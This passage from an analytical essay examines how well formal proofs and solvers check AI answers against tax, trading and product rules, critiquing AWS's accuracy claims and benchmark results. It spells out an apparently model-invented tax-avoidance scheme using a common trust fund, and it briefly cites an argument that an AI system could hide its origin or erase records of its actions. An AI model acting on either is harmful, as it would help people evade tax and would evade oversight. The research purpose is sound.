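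Without credits, the senior pays $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents too much. With credits, the fee rises to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. But the senior can buy $15 in credits for $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or just under $35.34 with tax. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid. The solver returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the senior gets in and one in which they don't.

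AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, says that the service reports its findings but doesn't block anything. Customers who want their assistant to give only proven answers must add that restriction themselves. The guide also warns that "valid" covers only what the policy's variables capture. For example, if no variable records whether a doctor's note is genuine, a student who uses a fake one to claim the right to hand in homework late may still get the verdict "valid".

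### What "99% soundness" measures

In logic, a sound system never proves anything false. Bayless and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%, but they use the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (false acceptances / all decisions).

An updated version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results from a test based on ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. The researchers turned right answers into wrong ones by removing a condition, reversing the claim or combining contradictory conditions. The resulting set had 377 valid examples and 186 others. They ran each example three times with uncorrected policy translations, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

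The service wrongly approved 10 of the 1,689 answers, so its soundness was 99.4%. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers and missed the other 85%. A program that approved nothing would have had a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the answers were valid.

| Method | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved |
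|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a theorem prover | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |

Amazon's checks score higher on soundness than the language-model judges mainly because they seldom approve anything. When they did approve an answer, they were wrong 5.6% of the time, compared with 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which approved more than three times as many valid answers. Amazon's checks made only ten of these errors, too few to establish a difference of that size. Because each example ran three times, the ten errors could come from as few as four examples.

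An and colleagues measure how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval, which they argue is what a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know. That is sensible for the company, but a customer who has just received an approval wants to know how often approvals are wrong. At the measured rates, about 1.3% of approvals would be wrong if 90% of the chatbot's answers were valid, and almost 11% if only half were.

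The researchers also argue that missing a valid answer is tolerable, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to an employee. In a trial with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But the service itself judged the revised answers, so the trial doesn't show how many of the new approvals were correct. On the ConditionalQA examples, ten rounds raised approvals from 10.5% to 23.6%, and the researchers then had other systems judge the results. By the paper's figures, one of these, a panel of three language models, rejected roughly four in ten of the answers that Amazon's checks had approved. The panel was so strict in the main test that it missed two thirds of the valid answers, so the true error rate, which nobody has measured, is probably much lower.

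Human review of the rules seems to help a lot. In a case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, the automatic translation contained one rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and another that passengers who are denied boarding do get one. The conflict was found when the service returned the verdict "impossible" on a question about denied boarding. Such conflicts usually arise between a general rule and an exception elsewhere in the text. After several hours of corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 invalid ones, down from two. However, about two thirds of the test cases had been available during the corrections. Even if all 18 invalid answers had been new, zero wrong approvals would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%.

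### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS's advertising is less careful than the research. In its launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Taken literally, this means the service recognizes up to 99% of correct responses. In An and colleagues' test, it recognized 14.9% of them, and it correctly judged whether an answer was valid 42.4% of the time. The notice doesn't describe the test behind the 99% figure, which may have differed from An and colleagues' test.

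AWS repeated the figure on June 16, 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. That month it also introduced tools that help customers correct their policies. AWS's blog post about the tools, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, says the checks reach up to 99% "on unambiguous translations from natural language to formal logic". The post cites the launch announcement for this claim, but the announcement does not limit the figure to unambiguous translations.

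The condition matters because it excludes cases in which the translations disagree, and most of the difficulty lies in translation. AWS acknowledges in its notice about the new tools, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. One of the tools rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations less common. This should increase coverage, but if a clearer description is wrong, all three models may produce the same mistaken translation.

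### What a wrong tax answer costs

Counting errors treats a mistake of one dollar like a mistake of 10,000. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme instead estimate what errors and abstentions would cost. They imagine a company that prepares tax returns with AI, pays for its own mistakes and sends a customer to a human expert whenever the system abstains. For each case, they charge

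- the full amount of any overstatement of the tax,
- 20% of any understatement that exceeds both 5,000 dollars and 10% of the true tax,
- 270 dollars for an abstention, the average amount Americans spend on filing their taxes, and
- nothing otherwise.

If the true tax is $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000, an answer of $10,000 costs $2,000, and an abstention costs $270. But an answer of $16,000 costs nothing, although it is $4,000 too low. The 20% charge on large understatements copies a real penalty, but the formula ignores interest and the trouble of an audit, so it penalizes low guesses too lightly.

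The researchers used 100 cases from SARA, a dataset based on nine sections of the US tax code. The task in each case is to calculate how much tax someone owes. In the first method, a model answered directly. In the second, it translated both the statutes and the case into a Prolog program, and the system abstained if the program didn't run properly within ten seconds. In the third, people had already translated the statutes, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases as examples. The researchers also tested systems that answered only if two attempts agreed.

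| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| o3 translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 translates facts only, twice | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
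| GPT-4.1 translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer and translated facts must agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

GPT-5 without a solver got three quarters of the cases right but cost more than a system that never answers. The only system in the table that answered questions and made no mistakes cost $143.10 per case, all of it from its 53 abstentions, while the cheapest system was wrong nine times.

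GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 gave almost the same numbers of right and wrong answers when they translated only the facts, but GPT-4.1's errors and abstentions together cost nearly 16 times as much. Excluding abstentions, GPT-5's nine errors cost about 228 dollars in total and GPT-4.1's eight errors about 23,450 dollars. A few very large errors can produce such a difference, so the margin of error for GPT-4.1's estimated cost is larger than the estimate itself.

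Requiring GPT-5 to get the same result twice removed three errors but made the system more expensive. The remaining six errors still cost 228 dollars in total, so the three that disappeared had apparently cost nothing under the formula, while the five additional abstentions cost 1,350 dollars. (The paper's text attributes the price of $15.78 to the system with two matching attempts. This can't be right, since that system's ten abstentions alone cost 27 dollars per case.)

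These prices don't apply to real tax returns. SARA's creators edited the statutes to be self-contained and unambiguous, which removed much of the difficulty of tax law. After OpenAI used one of the cases to present GPT-4 in 2023, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme replied in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) that they had never intended SARA as a real-world example of tax preparation. The dataset's answer to that case, $10,598, would be correct only if the edited statutes were the law. The cases have also been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, a problem that *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) examines for tax law.

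### Formal rules without a formal check

VERAFI, a system for questions about companies' financial reports, covers a similar subject to Mavani's finance assistant but uses a different method. To build it, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) used Amazon's tools to translate accounting and reporting requirements into more than 80 formal rules. The system puts these rules in the prompt of an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, which may misapply or ignore them, and no solver checks the agent's answer.

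The researchers tested it on questions about four companies, including Boeing and American Express. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the answers:

| System | Factual correctness |
|---|---|
| Model with retrieved passages from the reports | 52.4% |
| The same, plus a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| The same, plus the rules in the prompt | 94.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary tools. The article attributes the last 4.3 points to the rules, but the two prompts also differ in other instructions. The article doesn't give the number of questions. Its retrieval scores are consistent with a set of 21, in which case 4.3 points would be less than one question.

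The printed examples of the rules are mostly definitions of financial ratios, such as current assets divided by current liabilities. Correct definitions are useful, but they don't establish that the accounts comply with accounting standards. An AI judge that compares an answer with a company's report can't detect false figures in the report, so it would have marked an answer that included Wirecard's missing cash as correct.

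### Rules about duties and permissions

*Deontic reasoning* means working out what someone must, may or must not do under a set of rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) contains 6,232 such tasks, covering federal taxes (including SARA), airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. A model either answers directly or writes a Prolog program that contains both the rules and the facts.

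The researchers chose a hard subset in each field, so the scores are a poor guide to typical cases. On 35 hard tax calculations, the best result was 44.4%, by OpenAI's o3 with a Prolog program. On 80 hard baggage cases, o3 got 90.8% right with worked examples and 18.5% without them. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, no model scored above 47 out of 100 on a measure where random guessing would score about 50 if both answers were equally common. The margins of error are wide, about 16 points in either direction for the tax calculations.

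Programs led to more abstentions than direct answers, because some of them didn't run, and to fewer wrong answers. But most failures with programs were still wrong answers. A program that runs has passed only a very weak check, because Prolog, like Z3 in the contract experiment, doesn't detect when the rules have been misread.

The benchmark may also underestimate how hard formalization is, because it includes only tasks that a language model had already formalized at least once. A model wrote the reference program for each task, and the researchers discarded the task if two attempts failed to produce a program with the right answer. For the immigration appeals, the "right" answer is what the appeals office decided, which may differ from a correct reading of the law.

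Some of the scores were out of date within two months. In June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, in *DAR*, gave models the statute as a searchable file and tools for running code. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. The same tools made weaker models less accurate. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

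Even these results come from models well behind the best of late 2026, and the GPT models ran with reasoning turned off. The tax program that Han and colleagues built with GPT-6 got every return in its test right, so newer models would probably score higher on SARA and DeonticBench. Researchers still use parts of DeonticBench, though. *FOCUS* (2026), published in October, trains and tests AI agents on the benchmark's tax and baggage cases.

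Amazon's coverage should also improve, since better models translate more consistently. False acceptances are less certain to become rarer, because better models may still misread the text in the same way.

### A theorem about systems that never err

However good the models become, there is a mathematical limit to what a system without errors can do. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

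- It is *safe*, meaning that it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
- It is *trusted*, meaning that people assume it is safe.
- It is an *AGI*, meaning that whenever a person can provably solve a particular problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Take an AI system that answers questions about whether programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program that asks the system about the program itself. If the system answers that the program stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. The core of the argument is short enough to check in Lean:

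```
theorem must_abstain (SaysStops Stops : Prop)
    (program : Stops ↔ ¬ SaysStops)
    (safe : SaysStops → Stops) : Stops ∧ ¬ SaysStops := by
  have h : ¬ SaysStops := fun s => program.mp (safe s) s
  exact ⟨program.mpr h, h⟩
```

The symbol `↔` means "exactly when". The assumption `program` describes the program's behavior, and `safe` states that the system is right if it says the program stops. It follows that the program does stop and that the system never says so. Anyone who trusts the system can therefore prove that the program stops, but the system can't give that answer without making it false. (This version assumes that the system always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without these assumptions.)

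A proof-gated assistant could prove `must_abstain` itself, because the theorem is conditional on the assistant's safety. It still couldn't drop that condition and report that the program stops. Its developers could build a new version that handles this program correctly, but then someone could write another program that queries the new version.

The problem remains even if the system may answer with a probability that only has to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If such a system always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system always abstains.

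The theorem has little practical effect because its definitions are so strict. A single unsolved problem disqualifies a system as an AGI, even if it solves every problem anyone cares about. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that their examples all refer to the system itself. But they suggest, more speculatively, that programs that consult a general-purpose AI system about themselves may not be so implausible in future.

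The theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines. If the program sends its question to a mathematician named Ana instead of an AI system, Ana can't truthfully answer that the program stops, but her colleagues can. Likewise, a second AI system could solve the problem that the first can't solve.

Most compliance questions don't involve this kind of self-reference. A program can always calculate whether 150,000 dollars is at most a tenth of 2,000,000, and whether a dinner is reasonable is unsettled for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorems. Amazon's checks failed to approve 962 valid answers, but none of the questions asked the service to predict its own verdict.

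## What a proof of compliance counts for in law and regulation

The weight of a proof of compliance in a dispute depends on the law and on how often the system that issued it is wrong. Normally the proof is one piece of evidence among others, but a legislature or regulator can decide that anyone who passes a formal test counts as compliant. It then matters much less whether the test's formula means the same as the original rule, because the law has adopted the formula.

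### Tests that the law makes decisive

A *safe harbor* is a provision that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. When a company buys its own shares, it can push up their price, and it may be hard to tell whether it meant to manipulate the market. Since 1982, the SEC's Rule 10b-18 has offered such companies a safe harbor. To qualify, they must use a single broker on any one day, stay out of the market at the opening and shortly before the close, pay no more than the highest independent bid or the last independent price, and normally buy no more than 25% of the stock's average daily volume. If 400,000 shares change hands on an average day, the company can normally buy up to 100,000 in a day under the safe harbor. A company that buys more loses the protection, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law.

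Since 1985, EU legislation on many products has stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission requests a standard, reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard then benefit from a *presumption of conformity*, which shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For instance, EU law requires that parts of toys for children under three be too large to swallow or inhale. Under the standard EN 71-1, no part may fit entirely inside a cylinder 31.7 millimeters wide.

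Governments can also publish a legal rule as a program alongside its text, an approach known as *rules as code*. New South Wales did this in 2020 with its rules for charity raffles and similar games, but the written text remained the law. In Germany, the Income Tax Act requires the finance ministry to publish a flowchart for calculating by machine the tax that employers withhold from wages, and the ministry issues a new version every year. The Act even lets the flowchart depart from some of the Act's rules if the result stays close to what an annual tax assessment would give.

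| Arrangement | What passing the test establishes | What can still override it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor for share purchases | Their timing, price and volume alone don't make them manipulation | Evidence that they were part of a scheme to evade securities law |
| Presumption of conformity for toys | The toy meets the requirements that the standard covers | Evidence that the toy is dangerous |
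| German flowchart for wage tax | The employer has withheld the right amount | The employee's annual tax assessment |

Because of these overrides, a company with a perfect proof can still lose. Without them, a manufacturer with such a proof could keep selling a toy that children choke on.

### The European standards for AI

The EU's AI Act also relies on harmonized standards, but they are late. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Others have until August 2028.

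In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the standards bodies in charge, decided as an exceptional measure that they can publish a standard without the usual final vote if the consultation on its draft has a positive outcome. They would then deal with any comments in the next version, so a standard could gain legal effect before known objections to it are answered.

EN 18286, on quality management, was one of the first drafts to reach consultation. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, sells the standard and shows sample pages from a January 2026 draft. A company that follows the standard gets the presumption only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the same committee is writing an overview of the AI standards, but the overview itself will never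 confer the presumption. Work on the standards was still under way in late November 2026, when the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice, but signing has an even weaker effect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code does not bind companies or courts, but that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust".

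A proof would contribute little to compliance with EN 18286, because the standard covers quality management, which is about how a company organizes its work. The presumption of conformity can make a standard decisive even if its requirements are not formally specified.

### A limit of five million shares

Some legal duties require people to choose a suitable test, so passing a test can't be enough to comply. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to have controls "reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory, and other risks" of this business. The controls must block orders above "appropriate" credit or capital thresholds and orders of an unreasonable price or size. They must also catch duplicates, such as the second order for 150,000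 dollars that the 10% rule didn't catch.

Rashie and Rashi claim that their Lean-Agent Protocol "directly" satisfies this rule, because Lean would reject every order above the limit. Merrill Lynch's experience shows why that isn't enough. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm had set a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. A single order could therefore equal about 63 days of trading and still pass. In Lean, such a control might look like this:

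```
def send (order : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if order ≤ 5000000 then some order else none

theorem under_limit (order sent : Nat) (h : send order = some sent) :
    sent ≤ 5000000 := by
  unfold send at h
  split at h
  · cases h; assumption
  · cases h
```

The function `send` releases orders of up to 5 million shares and blocks larger ones. The theorem is that every order it releases is within that limit. The same proof works if the limit is changed to 25 million in both the function and the theorem. Merrill used that higher limit for some other trading strategies.

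Between late 2012 and mid-2014, erroneous orders from Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times. In May 2013, one of them made Anadarko Petroleum's share price fall by 99% and recover within seconds. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* (2016) reports that Merrill had periodically reviewed its controls and concluded that they were working as expected, but had never considered in those reviews whether such high limits were effective. After the SEC began to investigate, the firm cut its 25-million-share limits to 50,000. It paid $12.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

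FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's regulator, still criticizes firms for setting unreasonable thresholds and for keeping no record of why their thresholds are reasonable. A firm could add a condition to its Lean policy that no order exceed 5% of a stock's average daily volume. That condition would have stopped Merrill's worst orders, but a firm using it would have to justify the 5%.

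The rule also requires "direct and exclusive control", a phrase about who controls the safeguards. Rashie and Rashi misread it when they argue that a filter that blocks 99.9% of forbidden trades fails this requirement because some trades could get through. FINRA criticizes firms that rely on outside vendors' tools without understanding how they work, and a firm that lets Aristotle translate its policy into Lean could easily end up in that position.

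A proof is still good evidence of compliance with part of the rule. Unlike any number of test orders, it shows that no order above the limit gets through, whatever an AI trading system proposes.

### Who signs and who pays

The Market Access Rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the broker's controls comply. The SEC found that Merrill had violated this requirement as well. A broker may assign certain controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but this does not relieve the first broker of any obligation. A certificate from a software vendor is unlikely to relieve it either.

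Engineers face a similar rule when they seal a design. In July 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed a change that doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, and nobody had properly checked those connections. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but Missouri revoked their licenses. In 1988 an appeals court upheld the decision, holding that an engineer who seals drawings takes responsibility for them.

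Lawyers can't pass responsibility to software either. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI, but lawyers who sign a brief must make sure it is accurate. American auditing standards let auditors use the work of a company's specialist, such as a valuation expert, but require them to evaluate the specialist's data, methods and significant assumptions. Auditors would have to evaluate a Lean certificate in much the same way, except that they wouldn't need to recheck the reasoning from its assumptions.

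A good certificate could make it clearer who was responsible for what. The theorem `beam_ok_if` held only if the bridge's permanent load was at most 33 kilonewtons per meter. An engineer who relied on that theorem to sign off on the bridge, without having the load measured, would find it hard to claim to have taken reasonable care. If the load had instead been a number inside a definition, some of the blame might shift from the engineer to the person who typed it in.

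The company that sold the verification software may owe nothing. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that software developers are generally hard to sue in the United States and disclaim liability in their contracts. The EU's revised product liability law will treat software put on the market after December 9, 2026 as a product, but it covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, not fines for breaking trading rules. A bank that wants protection against a mistranslated policy would have to negotiate a warranty that covers the translation.

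### Checking a certificate without trusting an expert

Steve Omohundro argued that people who can check a proof of a bridge's safety no longer have to trust an expert. His *Regulating AGI* applies this argument to powerful AI. It argues that liability law would fail there because an AI system could hide its origin or erase records of its actions, leaving victims with nobody to sue. Provable contracts would block harmful actions beforehand. Humans would define the rules, and machines would check each action because people are too slow and too easy to manipulate.

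Omohundro is right about the proof itself. A small investor with a laptop can check that `under_limit` follows from the definition of `send` as reliably as the SEC can. But the investor also needs to know whether 5 million shares is a sensible limit, and the proof doesn't help with that. People need expertise in the subject to judge the definitions, and they need access to evidence, such as bank records or measurements of a bridge, to judge the inputs.

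The definitions may also be long. Omohundro notes that formal descriptions have been found to be four to ten times as long as informal ones. At that rate, a 50-page rulebook would become 200 to 500 pages of code. People also need access to the definitions to check them, and standards bodies normally sell harmonized standards. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing several of these standards, most of them on toys, because such standards form part of EU law.

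Still, certificates could reduce how often people need an expert. If a thousand firms use the same definition of "available capital", experts need to vet it only once, much as the Riemann proof relied on a statement that number theorists had already vetted. But if the definition is wrong, all thousand firms will make the same mistake.

Liability law makes up for much of what the proof leaves out, because it gives people a reason to get the definitions and inputs right. Omohundro's objection applies when nobody can identify the system or its owner, but a bank that uses a compliance assistant can be identified and located.

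### A tamper-evident log of proofs

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a way to preserve evidence of what an AI system proved and when. An authority publishes a test φ that a computer can always decide. If *x* stands for the signed inputs and *y* for the AI system's output, the output complies exactly when

φ(*x*, *y*) = 1.

The company that wants to use the output has independent validators check a proof that the output meets the specification. Before acting on the output, the company records a commitment to the question, specification, output, proof, validator version and time in an append-only ledger. It reveals the proof only in an audit.

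A common way to make such a commitment is to combine the record *m* with a random number *r* and publish *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. Competitors can't work out from the published value what the company did, and the company can't later present a different record that matches it.

Suppose the investment firm's assistant approves the $150,000 trade at 10:31, based on $2,000,000 in available capital. Six months later, an auditor discovers that $800,000 of that capital was collateral for a loan. The firm can't claim that it used a different figure or an older version of the policy, or that it ran the check before the trade if it ran it afterward. A proof alone doesn't show which figure and policy version the firm used or when it ran the check, because someone can write a proof at any time.

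The ledger would not have prevented the mistake, though. Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope whether inputs are authentic and specifications are correct, so the ledger would record the wrong capital figure. An auditor would also have to compare the ledger with the broker's records to find trades that the firm never logged. If the assistant submitted ten versions of an order before one passed, the ledger would show only the last, unless the rules required entries for failed attempts.

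If an authority published the test, that would settle which definition counts, much as a harmonized standard does, but the definition could still be unlawful. In Robodebt, the authority was the Australian government, and a ledger would have recorded that hundreds of thousands of calculations followed the formula correctly, even though the formula was wrong.

### Searching for loopholes

A decisive formal test gives people a reason to look for actions that pass it but defeat its purpose. Companies did this with leases at 89% of an asset's value, Lehman Brothers did it with Repo 105, and a malicious designer might do it with a bridge. AI could make such actions much easier to find.

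One method is to search a formal model of the law. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) let virtual agents try sequences of actions that the model allows, and treat a large profit as a sign of a potentially illegal tax strategy. They hope a larger version will expose unknown schemes to the public, but translating the law into code takes a lot of work.

Another method is to have language models work directly from the legal texts. The Shelter Check project aims to find tax strategies before accountants and lawyers do, so that tax authorities and legislators can respond. For the project's first large test, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructed 36 known American strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours. Twenty-one relied on clever use of legal wording, and the others postponed taxes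 or shifted income to someone taxed less.

The researchers distinguish *viable* strategies from *correct* ones. A viable strategy has a "reasonable basis" in the law, which can protect taxpayers who disclose it from penalties even if a court later rejects it. A correct strategy would hold up in court. American tax law therefore already gives some legal effect to arguments that turn out to be wrong, and a proof based on one defensible reading of a statute might well show that a strategy is viable without showing that it is correct.

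To test whether models could recognize bad strategies, the researchers broke each of the 36 strategies by changing one step. Claude Sonnet 4 still judged 20 of them viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and o3 12. None of the three models judged any of the broken strategies correct, but the researchers had revised the changed steps until none did.

Two older models also had to invent complete strategies from the relevant legal texts, a set of facts and a goal. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies would work, and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. One of o1-preview's appears to be new. With invented figures, it goes like this:

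1. A taxpayer holds 90% of a common trust fund. The fund makes two opposite bets, one of which loses $100 while the other gains $100.
2. The fund closes the losing bet, and $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
3. The other investors put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%.
4. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

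The fund has made no money, but the taxpayer can report a loss of $80. Closing both bets in the same year avoids the restrictions Congress placed on such pairs of bets.

All of these models are far behind the best of late 2026, which would probably find more strategies that work. The 2025 models also judged each other's ideas poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 graded at least half of the strategies it reviewed more favorably than the expert did. A formal model of the law would make the grading more reliable, but only on whether a strategy works within that formal model.

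The same search can help tax authorities and tax avoiders, so Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 strategies and gave the full set to researchers at the US tax agency. The authorities have the harder task because they have to close every loophole, while an adviser needs only one. The best time to run the search is before a law passes, when legislators can close a loophole by changing a sentence in the draft.

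American courts can also reject a strategy that complies with every specific provision. Under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose apart from saving federal income tax. The trust fund strategy might well fail this test. The doctrine is effective partly because nobody can calculate in advance exactly which transactions it covers, but this also means honest taxpayers can't always prove that it doesn't cover theirs.
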